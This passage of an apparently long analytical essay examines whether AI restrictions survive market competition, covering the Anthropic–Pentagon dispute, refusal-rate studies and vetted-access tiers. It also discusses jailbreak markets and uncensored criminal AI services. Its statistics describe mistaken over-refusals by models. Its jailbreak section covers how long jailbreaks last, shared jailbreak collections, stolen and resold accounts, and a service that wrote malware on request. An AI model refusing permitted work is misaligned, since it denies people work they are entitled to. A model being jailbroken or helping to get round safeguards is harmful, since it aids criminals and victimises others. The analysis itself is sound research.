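5. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

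Anthropic had already relaxed some restrictions to win the business, but it kept two it considered essential. This is roughly what one would expect if buyers can get a developer to relax some restrictions but not all of them.

Anthropic's rivals were more accommodating. xAI agreed to supply the department for all lawful uses. OpenAI made an agreement for classified systems just after Anthropic refused, and said that its terms still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as it claims, the department objected less to the limits than to a supplier insisting on wording and interpreting them itself. If they only repeat what the law already forbids, OpenAI accepted weaker limits than Anthropic was willing to.

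The department's complaints also changed in scope. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two described in the court's opinion. A missile maker might still be able to use a model barred from fully autonomous weapons, but it could hardly use one barred from all weapons work.

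Even this customer found it hard to leave. The department used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted by Freedom Bunker. In May, Michael treated Anthropic's Mythos model as a separate matter because it was unusually good at finding security holes. In terms of the switching condition, the department put a very high value on the few blocked uses, but the capability gap and the cost of switching were also large.

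### How the courts ruled

The government relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that, early in the litigation, a federal court in California had blocked a broader ban on Claude, while the appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the Pentagon keep its own exclusion in force during the case. Defence contractors had to certify that they weren't using Claude in military work, but could use it elsewhere.

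The final rulings also diverged. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department under a procurement law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

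The majority looked beyond the two prohibitions and accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing things the contract allowed. A buyer with that fear would pay to avoid a supplier that could add restrictions later, even if today's model refused nothing important. Any business that relies on a model someone else controls has a milder version of the same worry.

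Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court was likely to rehear it.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national-security officials supported Anthropic in a lawsuit. They argued that companies cannot commit to safeguards if the department may exclude them over any safeguard it dislikes. The officials were taking a side, but the incentive they describe is real. MacAskill and Davidson expected governments to make such demands, and a company without Anthropic's commercial sales might have had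 to accept them.

### What happened to Anthropic's sales

Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly during the dispute. The figures up to May come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The figure in the last row is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that the blogger thezvi cites in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Period | Annualised revenue | The dispute |
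|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | The military is using Claude |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic refuses the new terms |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | The department orders Claude's removal |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | Removal continues |
| Late May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Removal continues |
| July to September 2026 | About $67 billion | Anthropic wins in California and loses in Washington |

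Even if the whole $200 million of the lost contract had fallen within a single year, it would have been about 0.6% of the $35 billion Anthropic took in over the twelve months to September. The dispute's wider effects could be much larger, because contractors had to drop Claude from military work and other customers might have been scared off. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares, that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

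Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has confirmed that estimate, and Anthropic has a reason to make it large, since it was asking judges to recognise the harm. If the true loss were $3 billion a year, it would equal about 9% of that $35 billion, which would be serious but bearable for a fast-growing company.

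The prospectus also contains the closest thing to a retention figure in any of these cases. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% as of September 2026. For every $100 that customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even counting those who had cut back or left. Existing customers' total spending therefore did not fall, but many of them could still have left. The figure would be the same if half had left and the rest were spending 18 times as much.

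Growth slowed later in the year. Revenue rose to about two and a half times its first-quarter level in the second quarter, immediately after the designation, and then rose 45% in the third. The 45% rise implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion of the first half's $16.3 billion for the first quarter. Thezvi blames the slowdown on users' dislike of several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI, problems over data retention and perhaps the season. If he is right, customers reacted more to the quality of the models than to the dispute.

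Better models could also have brought in enough sales to hide a loss caused by the dispute. Demand for AI coding tools was rising fast in early 2026, and without the dispute Anthropic might have grown even faster, or more slowly because it had less publicity. The safest conclusion is that a developer can lose a very large customer over a conduct restriction and still prosper if most of its sales are elsewhere. A start-up that sold only to the military would have lost all its revenue if it had refused and been dropped.

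### Whether mainstream models are becoming less restricted

The fifth prediction was that the surviving mainstream models would become less restricted, and their refusal rates do seem to have fallen. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics, such as gun policy. Every two weeks, their system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat each passage and recorded what they refused.

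The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had reduced refusals. In the ordinary conversations Kireyev studied, GPT-4.1-mini refused about a third as often as its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini, though the users and their requests may also have changed.

Refusals increased on some topics. Dai and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel in August 2025, and that GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers suggest links to the war in Gaza and to a bill in Texas, but their only evidence is the timing. Most users would never have noticed either change, so neither is likely to have driven many people away.

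When a company doesn't intend to censor encyclopedias, its model's refusal to repeat a Wikipedia article is nearly always a mistake. DeepSeek's refusals on topics sensitive in China are an exception, since Chinese law requires some of them. Most of the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 therefore probably came from fewer mistakes. Competition may well have encouraged this, because mistaken refusals annoy customers and protect nobody, but the drop doesn't show that OpenAI dropped a restriction it intended.

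Total refusal rates can mislead about whether a developer has loosened its restrictions. In an invented example, users send 10,000 requests, of which 100 break the developer's rules. An older model refuses 80 of those 100 and mistakenly refuses 320 of the others, for a total rate of 4%. Its successor refuses 90 of the 100 but only 60 of the others, for a total of 1.5%. Customers will find the new model much less restricted, even though it enforces the developer's rules more strictly.

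Developers have loosened some of their intended limits and kept or tightened others. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it would give more weight to "intellectual freedom", then abandoned its plan for erotica and tightened its rules for teenagers. Meta cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national-security customers but kept two limits and lost a contract because of them. xAI loosened its limits considerably, then had to tighten its limits on images. These decisions don't show a steady loosening, and much of the pressure on developers came from courts, governments and investors as well as customers.

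Li and colleagues found that newer models still refuse most plainly harmful requests, but this was measured at only one point in time. Sending every new generation the same harmful prompts, along with harmless prompts that look dangerous, would show separately whether developers are correcting mistaken refusals and whether they are giving up limits.

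## Jailbreaks and criminal AI services

Someone who jailbreaks a model dislikes its restrictions enough to spend effort getting around them, but keeps using the model because she values its ability. If she subscribes, the developer keeps receiving her payments, at least until it notices the jailbreak and closes her account.

### Why jailbreak a model instead of replacing it

Someone with a blocked request can jailbreak the restricted model or send the request to an uncensored one. Let j be the effort of jailbreaking, including failed attempts, and let s be the effort of setting up the second model, both spread over her blocked requests. With g as the capability gap, jailbreaking is the better choice when

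j < g + s

Many people on criminal forums seem to be in this position. *Dark AI* (2026), by the security company BI.ZONE, analyzes more than 7,400 underground posts about AI. Over 77% were about getting around the limits of public models, and 22% were about uncensored models. Discussion peaked between December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to the release of Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and several other major models. Posters who cared only about the absence of restrictions would have had little reason to be interested in a better restricted model.

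The ratio of 77 to 22 probably exaggerates the preference, though, because jailbreaks stop working and people have to ask for new ones, while someone who has downloaded a working uncensored model may never need to post again. Jailbreaks are also free to try, and some beginners may not know that uncensored models exist.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) supports the same reading with examples instead of counts. It finds that commercial models remain the productive choice even for people with openly malicious aims. Forum members estimated that a good self-hosted model costs $5,000 to $50,000, and a seller of hacking tools called running one "more of a burden than something productive", so g and s are both large for these people.

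ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a shift in the other direction. Criminals still jailbreak the best models when they need high-quality output, but their more lasting preference appears to be shifting to uncensored open-weight models, which behave predictably and don't depend on a provider. Both companies generalise from posts they selected, so neither can say how many people have switched. They could both be right if j is rising and more people are starting to find an uncensored model worth the effort.

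### How long jailbreaks last

Some evidence suggests that j is rising. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums and found that a jailbreak now usually works for a few days to a week. Check Point Research found people being told that easy public jailbreaks for Claude no longer exist, and that new ones are expensive to develop because Anthropic eventually closes the accounts used.

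The sooner a jailbreak stops working, the more time users spend searching per answer. Suppose it takes an hour to find a working jailbreak, and the user has five blocked requests a day. A jailbreak that lasts 30 days covers 150 requests, which is 24 seconds of searching per request, while one that lasts four days covers 20, which is three minutes per request. Someone who makes blocked requests only occasionally spends even longer per request, because the jailbreak may stop working before she needs it again.

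Users don't seem to have given up on jailbreaking. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that users' attempts remained stable over time while models' harmful answers fell significantly. If failed jailbreaks drove people to other products, attempts should have fallen too, unless newcomers replaced the people who left.

Some buyers will also pay to use the best models without having to jailbreak them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer vetted security teams accounts with looser limits on cybersecurity work, and ReliaQuest found a forum member selling such accounts for $140 at first and later for as much as $600. Another member claimed to have paid $500 for one. By comparison, a subscription to a copy of WormGPT, a well-known chatbot for criminals, cost $15 or $50 a month. ReliaQuest couldn't verify that the seller had any accounts,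 but the interest is consistent with people being willing to pay extra for a restricted model's abilities.

### How many people jailbreak

There are few good figures for the share of conversations that contain a jailbreak, but Kireyev's figures put an upper limit on the share in which a user tries one after a refusal. In ordinary traffic, GPT-4o refused users in 3.6% of conversations. If all of those users had written again and 20% of them had tried jailbreak tactics, which is the rate across all his models, that would be only 0.7% of conversations. This estimate leaves out people who open with a jailbreak, who could easily outnumber those who try one after a refusal.

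Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a community for sharing jailbreaks, had over 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). That is about one for every 5,200 weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. Some members had surely never jailbroken a model, and many people who jailbreak models never join a forum. They could use public collections such as JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. Its users voted for the jailbreaks that worked, and the most popular appeared at the top, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). Thousands of people could therefore use a jailbreak that one person had found, so counting jailbreaks or the people who write them doesn't indicate how many people use them.

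### The first services for criminals

Some sellers offer ready-made ways around AI models' restrictions. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of AI services built for cybercrime. The researchers found 212 in samples from February to September 2023, but only 14 were commercial. The other 198 were public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, websites that host user-made chatbots. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, and found the 14 commercial services in just 25 of them.

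The public projects on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary projects. But a website for sharing chatbots probably attracts people who enjoy testing limits, so this is better evidence of curiosity than of willingness to pay.

The original WormGPT, which cost €109 a month, is the only service whose income the study could trace. Its two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, so at most 84 customers paid through those addresses. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them. Other forum members reported the same experience with WormGPT.

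The researchers obtained samples of nine services, and by March 2024 only four still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI withdrew the old models they ran on, and two when their websites closed. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting advertisements would have greatly understated how many services had stopped working.

### Luciferus

*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes what the security company Sophos found when it investigated a hacking forum advertisement from 24 August 2026 for a more recent service, Luciferus. The seller offers it to people tired of jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and promises that it answers "without moral or ethical restrictions". A jailbreak fails once the developer fixes the weakness it exploits, whereas a model without safeguards should keep working.

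The pitch for Luciferus makes sense only if the seller expects potential customers to already use ChatGPT or Claude. It offers them reliability, but the model may well be weaker. The seller claims that the model is proprietary and has 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and suspects, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

The forum advertisement lists subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, plus a private version priced on request. The service's own website charges $22, $34.75 and $47.14, and Sophos found no explanation for the difference. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple piece of malware, it produced code, though Sophos didn't check whether the code worked. The promise of few refusals therefore seems true, unlike that of some rival services. Sophos reported on the advertisement within about three weeks of its appearance,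 too soon to tell how many people had subscribed or would stay subscribed.

### What buyers get for their money

Positive Technologies, a security company, and researchers at ITMO University examined leaked source code from another service using the WormGPT name. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that the service ran on an ordinary open-weight Mistral model instructed to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. It mostly retold public articles about cybersecurity, and its advertised ability to create self-altering viruses was invented. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. At $60 to $700 each, they would have spent between $12,000 and $140,000 in total.

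These buyers wanted a less restricted model but got a small, ordinary one role-playing as one. Their payments are evidence of demand for what the seller promised, but they don't show that a less restricted product satisfied anyone. Renewals can't show that these buyers value the promised product either, because they never received it.

Sellers in this market can easily cheat buyers. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) quotes a malware analyst who says that someone buying a tool for cyberattacks is unlikely to ask the police to help get their money back. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, a Sophos executive describes scammers who target would-be scammers who have little technical skill. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) calls many of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services, though it says some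 do offer uncensored answers.

According to Rapid7, the original WormGPT closed in August 2023, and later services using its name share none of its code. The name's survival is therefore not evidence that customers have stayed with one product for three years.

Some services sold as unrestricted depend on a developer that restricts its models. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that security researchers at ThreatDown traced Kriminal.ai, a chatbot sold to criminals, to rented access to xAI's Grok. In such cases the developer apparently still earns money from customers who thought they had switched to an unrestricted service. Criminals also use stolen accounts, which Rapid7 says often remain the default at the cheap end of the market. The account's owner then pays the developer for the criminal's use.

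The table adds prices that CyberScoop and Paubox reported for two other services.

| Service | On sale | Price | What investigators learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (original) | July 2023 | €109 a month | Researchers paid but got no access | *Malla* |
| BLACKHATGPT | August 2023 | $199 a month | Researchers paid but got no access | *Malla* |
| WormGPT 4 | 2025 | From $220 for lifetime access | Underlying model unknown | CyberScoop |
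| MessiahGPT | August 2026 | From $8 a month, after 50 free queries | Claims to be unrestricted | Paubox |
| Luciferus | August 2026 | $22 to $75 a month | Wrote malware code on request; probably uses Qwen | Markovic |
| WormGPT service with leaked code | 2026 | $60 to $700 | Ordinary Mistral model | Kommersant |

Cheap subscriptions seem to have become cheaper since 2023, when the lowest monthly price in the *Malla* study was $64.98. Free alternatives probably help keep prices down, since Lin and colleagues found experienced forum members teaching beginners to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT. But BI.ZONE still found subscriptions costing up to $990 a month.

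### Why posts and sales mislead in both directions

Known sales of criminal AI are small compared with the amount of discussion of AI on dark web forums. The security company Group-IB counted more than 23,000 new posts about AI and almost 300,000 replies on these forums in 2025, but found just over 1,000 users of AI models sold for crime, according to a SoylentNews story on its report. Many of the posts must have been about other uses of AI.

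Security companies sometimes treat such talk as evidence of use. In Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025), Resecurity cites a rise of over 200% in mentions and use of malicious AI tools on forums as a sign of "rapid adoption". Sellers, sceptics and journalists' stories all add to the mentions. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these tools but very little discussion of whether the tools were useful. They also never found more than 25 threads about WormGPT at any one time, and conclude that most criminals who adopt AI use mainstream products.

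Vedomosti reports that Group-IB found at least three sellers, charging $30 to $200 a month. As a rough estimate, a thousand customers at those prices would pay a total of $360,000 to $2.4 million a year. Even the higher figure is about a thirtieth of what Venice earns. Group-IB will have missed some sellers, but it would have to have missed nearly all of them for this market to matter to a large AI company.

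Other evidence suggests that forum posts and sales understate criminal demand. Sophos' *AI in the underground* notes that some criminals may experiment quietly and never post. Check Point Research describes a malware system called VoidLink, which at first looked like months of work by a team. One developer had produced it in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool from ByteDance, and investigators learned this only because he failed to protect his own files. No count of criminal AI customers includes him. Because he used a mainstream company's product, a count that included everyone like him might well show ordinary products in a stronger position.

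### Small sums and large harms

Unlike the role-players who account for most of the measurable demand, criminals want help harming other people, so their demand is closer to demand for agents without conduct restrictions. However, they mostly want text and code to use themselves, and only about 1% of BI.ZONE's posts dealt with using AI throughout an attack.

Criminals who buy these services can do harm far larger than the sums they spend. Group-IB reports that a complete fake identity, with an AI-generated face and voice, costs about $5, while fraud using such fakes caused $347 million in verified losses in one quarter. Those tools are different from chatbots, but a $35 chatbot subscription could easily lead to similarly disproportionate losses. Governments and victims therefore have good reason to worry about a service with only a few hundred customers.

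Whether an AI product survives competition depends on what buyers spend, which doesn't reflect victims' losses. A thief who uses Luciferus to steal $1 million adds one subscription to its sales, as does a curious teenager who cancels after a month. AI-assisted crime could therefore rise sharply while restricted products keep almost all their customers, including many of the criminals.

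## Why most use stays with restricted models

Developers of restricted models keep many customers who dislike the restrictions, mainly, it seems, because their models are better. Even some criminals would rather trick a strong restricted model than use a weak unrestricted one. Developers also offer less restricted versions to customers they have vetted, while payment companies, governments and cautious business buyers make unrestricted models harder to sell. None of these reasons depends on customers liking restrictions, and some may not last.

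### How far behind the alternatives are

The best models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January.

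Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. These scores are imprecise, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5 Pro.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the test.

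| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
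| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI's general estimates don't show the gap closing. They put it at three months in October 2025, slightly less than in May. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. But the private tests may exaggerate it, since the people running them often use open-weight models through outside hosts, whose faulty set-ups can make a model look worse than it is.

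The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing, though only in hacking. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

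If open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks, the capability gap protects restricted agents more than restricted chatbots. AISI treats the long exercise as weaker evidence because it had few such exercises and couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a plan going. It also warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

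### What a closing gap would do

A lag in months doesn't measure how much value a user loses by switching. An open-weight model that is four months behind may do most of a user's work equally well and fail only on the hardest requests. If it fails on 9% of her requests and the failed answers are worth nothing to her, g is 9%.

The invented population from the switching condition shows what happens as g falls. There, 95% of users have 0.5% of their requests blocked, 4% have 5% blocked and 1% have 40% blocked.

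| Capability gap (g) | Switching effort plus benefit of restrictions (k + b) | Total | Share of users who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 3% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 100% |

Even if the capability gap disappeared, the typical user wouldn't leave, because she would gain only 0.5% and lose 1% by switching. The gap mainly keeps people who meet many refusals from leaving. Most others stay because they have so little to gain, and they would leave only if switching became almost effortless and restrictions brought them almost no benefit.

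The condition leaves out price, which could lead far more people to switch models than refusals do. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was much larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. If a lower price were worth 5% per request to the typical user, she would leave the restricted model whenever the total was below 5.5%. At a total of 4%, she would leave even if it never refused her anything, and she might well choose an ordinary open-weight model that still refuses some requests. Anyone who counted only market share would mistake her switch for demand for fewer restrictions.

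The lag could also last for years but protect restricted developers less and less. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a job, further progress by closed models doesn't matter for that job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes. The six-month lead of closed models matters little to someone who wants such an attack.

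People who run models at home wait longer for the same performance. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card reach the level of the best models within a year.

Leading developers are trying to stay ahead. One way for competitors to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. When a request to Claude Fable 5 looks like distillation, Anthropic sends it to a weaker model.

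### One model with two sets of limits

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of security organisations. It also planned to let selected biology researchers use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards. On 1 September it replaced the two with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it describes as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

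In the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or distillation. If they find any, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions.

A weaker answer is usually better for the user than a refusal. If 5% of requests went to Opus 4.8 and its answers were worth 20% less, q × l would be only 5% × 20% = 1%. An open-weight model might not have given a better answer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 less capable at hacking than Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 can also refuse a request, and then the user gains nothing from the substitution.

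OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested both on advanced requests, such as getting past a login system.

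| Model and access | Advanced hacking requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI wrote the test, which measures whether the model answers, not whether the answer works. Still, removing the filters alone barely changed the result, so most of these refusals come from the model's training. OpenAI says it loosened the specialised model further after security researchers complained of persistent refusals. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version of that model, which OpenAI began releasing in September, also refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company plans to offer looser limits through Daybreak.

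Anthropic charged the same price for both of its June models, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, whereas many companies sell a basic version of a product to the public and a fuller one to professionals, usually for more. Anthropic's approved customers get looser limits by proving who they are. OpenAI's approved customers also accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the model.

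To see which users this keeps on restricted models, suppose a security tester has 40% of her requests blocked. As before, g is 8%, and k and b are 1% each. Assume she loses 3% per request to the trouble of getting approval and accepting monitoring, and keeps the benefit b with either restricted version.

| Her choice | Value per request if g = 8% | Value per request if g = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Public version only | 0.61 | 0.61 |
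| Approved version | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Public version, with blocked requests sent to an uncensored model | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Uncensored model only | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the larger gap, approval is her best choice, so the developer keeps one of the customers most likely to leave. Once g falls below 4%, she does better by skipping the paperwork and sending her blocked requests to an uncensored model. Whether vetted access keeps customers like her therefore depends on the capability gap. Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that freely available models have already made it impossible to confine hacking ability to well-meaning users.

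Many legitimate customers also cannot get approval. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). A German bank's security team may have the same legitimate need, but it has to use the public version or find another model. Resellers could reach some of these customers. OpenAI, for example, lets security companies use its controlled models in client work, with safeguards that can include identity checks.

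### Whether vetted access preserves restrictions

Vetted access lifts a content restriction for approved security testers, who can get attack code that the public can't. But the developer still limits how they may use it. OpenAI approves only authorised work, which means attacking systems whose owners have consented. Refusing to write attack code was partly a crude way to prevent unauthorised attacks, and once OpenAI knows who the customer is, it can forbid those attacks more directly.

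This arrangement works only if OpenAI can detect or punish violations. An approved customer could lie about having permission, and criminals have tried to buy and sell approved accounts. Even so, the arrangement is closer to replacing one restriction with another than to giving up restrictions.

The limits on the public version have loosened too. Anthropic made a public release less than three months after calling its existing safeguards insufficient for one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said that with Fable 5.1, medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and some users would see about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. If those cuts applied evenly to the sessions that had triggered a safeguard, the share of sessions triggering one would drop from under 5% to under 2%.

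Much of this probably corrected mistakes. Fable 5 had sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, and when Anthropic released it, the company said the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it would narrow them. Determining whether Anthropic also gave up limits it had wanted to keep would require knowing the share of harmful requests that each version blocks.

Customers seem to have played a part. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among different models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is some of the most direct evidence that restrictions push business customers away, but it comes from one man whose company benefits when customers use several models. Users who want to rely less on Claude may also still keep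 using it.

### Payments, app stores and hosts

A company that offers a less restricted AI product depends on other companies to process its payments and distribute the product. Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, tightened its rules in April 2025 to satisfy its card processor. The processor, which objected to explicit AI images, still stopped handling Civitai's payments on 20 May. Civitai kept operating and looked for other ways to take payments.

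Intermediaries can also back down. On 19 August 2021 OnlyFans, whose subscribers mostly pay for sexual material, said it would ban explicit content because of pressure from banks. It dropped the plan six days later, after getting assurances that it could keep taking payments. A small AI company would have less bargaining power than OnlyFans, which was a large business selling mostly human-made material.

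It is hard to say how much either dispute reduced sales. Civitai's users could look for another way to pay, download models for free or leave, and only the last two would necessarily reduce its revenue. It would be useful to compare the number of paying customers before the cut-off with the number a few months after it.

App stores have similar power over consumer products. In January 2026, US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores, which would have cut off its main route to new phone users. Governments were also putting pressure on xAI, so the effect of the senators' request alone is unclear. Websites that host models have less power, because copies of the uncensored models they remove often survive elsewhere.

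These payment limits will probably last for services that sell sexual images to the public, because payment companies earn only small fees from them and risk a scandal. Cryptocurrency weakens the limits somewhat, and Venice already uses its own token. The limits offer much less protection against agents without conduct restrictions, because a card company might notice that a website sells explicit pictures but can't easily tell that a purchasing agent lied to a supplier.

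### Law and business buyers

From 2 December 2026, the European Union will ban AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that sell in the EU will then be unable to win customers lawfully by offering such images, so competition should no longer push their rivals to offer them. The ban could last even if open-weight models catch up, but it doesn't cover other sexual content and will be hard to enforce against someone who runs a model at home.

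Liability should discourage large companies from dropping restrictions, because a company that sells a loosely restricted product to the public can face lawsuits, as Character.AI did. It may have little effect on free models, since the anonymous maker of an uncensored model is difficult to sue.

The US government has also made the restricted developers' best models harder to get. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after releasing them, to comply with a directive from President Trump that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Fable 5 was still unavailable two weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved, and objected to such limits becoming the norm.

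Trump signed an executive order that month setting up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before an advanced model's release. The review doesn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If every closed model waited the full 30 days and open-weight models didn't, a four-month lead would shrink by about a quarter. Daily figures from a marketplace such as OpenRouter could show where Fable 5's users went in June and how many returned, which would be a good test of how strongly capability keeps users with a model.

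Business buyers could be the most reliable source of demand for restrictions. A bank whose agent lies to a customer or leaks her records may face a fine, so it has reason to pay for an agent that won't. That would make b large in the switching condition. But there is little public evidence that businesses pay extra for a developer's restrictions.

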